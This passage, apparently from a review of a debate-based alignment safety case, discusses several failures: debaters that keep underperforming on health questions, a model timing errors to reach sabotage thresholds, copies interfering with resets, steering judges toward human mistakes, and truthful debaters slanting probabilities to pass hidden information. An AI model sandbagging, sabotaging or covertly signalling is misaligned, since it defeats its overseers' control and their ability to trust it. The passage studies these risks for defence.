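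With a perfect judge, the critic's detection of these lies rose from 8% to about 74% and was still rising when training ended. A critic without the initial tendency reached about 90%. The gap between the two critics was wider with weaker judges. Brown and colleagues could not tell how much of the wider gap came from the smaller penalty and how much from the noisier reward.

In the second experiment, both debaters trained under instructions to answer badly on health questions only. Their accuracy recovered well on other subjects but much more slowly on health, and extra rounds of debate slowed that recovery further. Collusion doesn't seem to be the reason, since the debaters agreed with each other less often on health questions than on others. The judges also tended to penalise attempts to hold back.

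Brown and colleagues think what the debaters learned on other subjects stopped carrying over to health. Only about 14% of the training questions concerned health, so the debaters had little direct practice. When the researchers raised the share to half, accuracy recovered equally fast on health and non-health questions. When the debaters were not instructed to answer badly, training on the other subjects alone restored almost all their accuracy on health.

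In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training overrode an instruction to mislead. The instruction applied to every problem, so the proposer practiced abandoning it throughout training. The comparison suggests that debaters may keep holding back longer on subjects that seldom come up in training. A trainer who knew which subject was affected could add more questions about it, but trainers usually wouldn't know.

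The experiment varied the number of rounds, not argument length. But if long arguments need many rounds, and those rounds make bad behaviour harder to remove, that would be a serious drawback.

### How many errors are too many

The fourth claim requires a limit on how much damage the remaining errors can do. Suppose the model takes 1,000 actions in a run with an error rate of 0.001, so it makes one error per run on average, and sabotage takes at least five bad actions. If errors are independent, the probability of five or more in a run is about 0.4%.

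A model that can choose when to err could make five errors in one run out of five and none in the others. It would still average one error per run, but 20% of its runs would contain the five errors needed for sabotage. The average guarantees only that the probability of that many errors in a run is at most 20%, since a higher probability would raise the average above one.

| Bad actions needed | Probability if errors are independent | Highest probability if the model chooses when to err |
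|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 26% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10% |

Raising the number of bad actions that sabotage requires therefore helps much less against deliberate errors than against accidental ones. The company would need an error rate 50 times lower to bring the 20% down to 0.4%. The first row also shows why Buhl and colleagues limit their case to settings where no single action can do great harm.

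Since they can't tell where the reward fails, they assume that every remaining error does as much damage as possible, and they don't rely on errors being independent. They do rely on runs being separate, because a model that could spread five bad actions over five runs would need only one error in each run to carry them all out. Resetting the datacentre is meant to prevent this, though they concede that the model might interfere with the reset, or that separate copies might coordinate without communicating because the copies are the same system.

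### When judges make the same mistake

When judges tend to err in the same direction, their errors can teach the model that a wrong answer is right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can cause such systematic errors in scalable oversight.

Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. They suggest testing judges in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers know the answers, but note that good performance there may not carry over to other subjects. In their plan, a model that imitates human judges would decide most debates. This model could add mistakes of its own or deliberately misrepresent human judgement.

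UK AISI proposes a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, but nobody knows which ones. The critic may replace up to that share of the human answers. With unlimited computation, the proposer can then win only if its argument would survive errors in any such set of answers.

How often people judge correctly depends on which questions are counted. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet. Debaters could learn to steer their debates so that half of the final questions come from that 1%. The judges would then be wrong about half the time, even though people would still be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions.

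A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε on questions without known answers. The reply was that spending more on human judgement would help in some cases. In others, one could raise ε until the method stopped being useful and then lower it slightly. That would make the method as cautious as it could be while still being useful, but it wouldn't show that people's errors were rare enough.

### Correct answers and honest answers

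Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, but an honest model can be mistaken, and a reward for correctness penalises honest mistakes. If judges share a false belief, the reward may favour a model that repeats it over one that honestly disagrees. Rewarding honesty directly would require comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, which the judge can't see.

However, Buhl and colleagues suggest that aiming for honesty could reduce the need for stable arguments, presumably because an honest model could answer "I don't know".

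A model can also mislead while giving only correct answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater with a true claim can often choose which facts to present, in what order and how to frame them. It can use this freedom to influence what the judge believes about something else.

They show this mathematically for doubly-efficient debate with noisy human answers, where the judge has to tolerate small inaccuracies in the probabilities the proposer states. By slanting them slightly, the proposer can still win with a true claim while conveying information about something unrelated. The amount of information grows with the square of the slant and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If it does, a proposer in a 10,000-round debate needs only a tenth of the slant to convey as much as a proposer in a 100-round debate.

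Longer debates can therefore give a debater more room to pursue another aim, even if every verdict is correct. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose checking groups of rounds for a persistent slant, which gives the judge more work. Their example is very different from ordinary misleading prose, but the same problem affects the research papers in the safety case. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a debate about whether a paper contains false claims might miss true claims that mislead.

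### Doubts about the case

One commenter objected that the sketch leaves most of the difficulty to the exploration guarantees. If a model knows a password that people could check but would never guess, ordinary training would almost never find it, so a complete guarantee would have to ensure that the model revealed it. The commenter thought this was nearly as hard as alignment itself, although milder cases seemed manageable. The commenter seems right about a guarantee that covers everything a model knows. A weaker guarantee might be enough for a model only slightly better than people, but a company would still need evidence that the model had not withheld the arguments that mattered.

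The same commenter doubted that anyone would know when to stop training, since more training would probably keep improving the debaters. Another commenter expected two superhuman debaters to compete at manipulating the judge instead of explaining subtle truths. The reply was that this is uncertain, but that manipulation is harder in debates that narrow to a single point, because a debater can lose over one inconsistency and can't hide it among many claims.

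Buhl and colleagues judge that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". In the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, they say they aren't confident that the argument's holes can be patched. They still consider the research worthwhile, partly because developers could combine a case like this with other kinds of evidence.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI systems doing alignment research could produce a convincing but false safety assessment without any intention to deceive. Models that share parameters and training data tend to make related mistakes, so ten studies that agree may be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. They argue that debate may not solve this because existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. In most sciences, later work can correct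 such a mistake, but here a company might deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the error.
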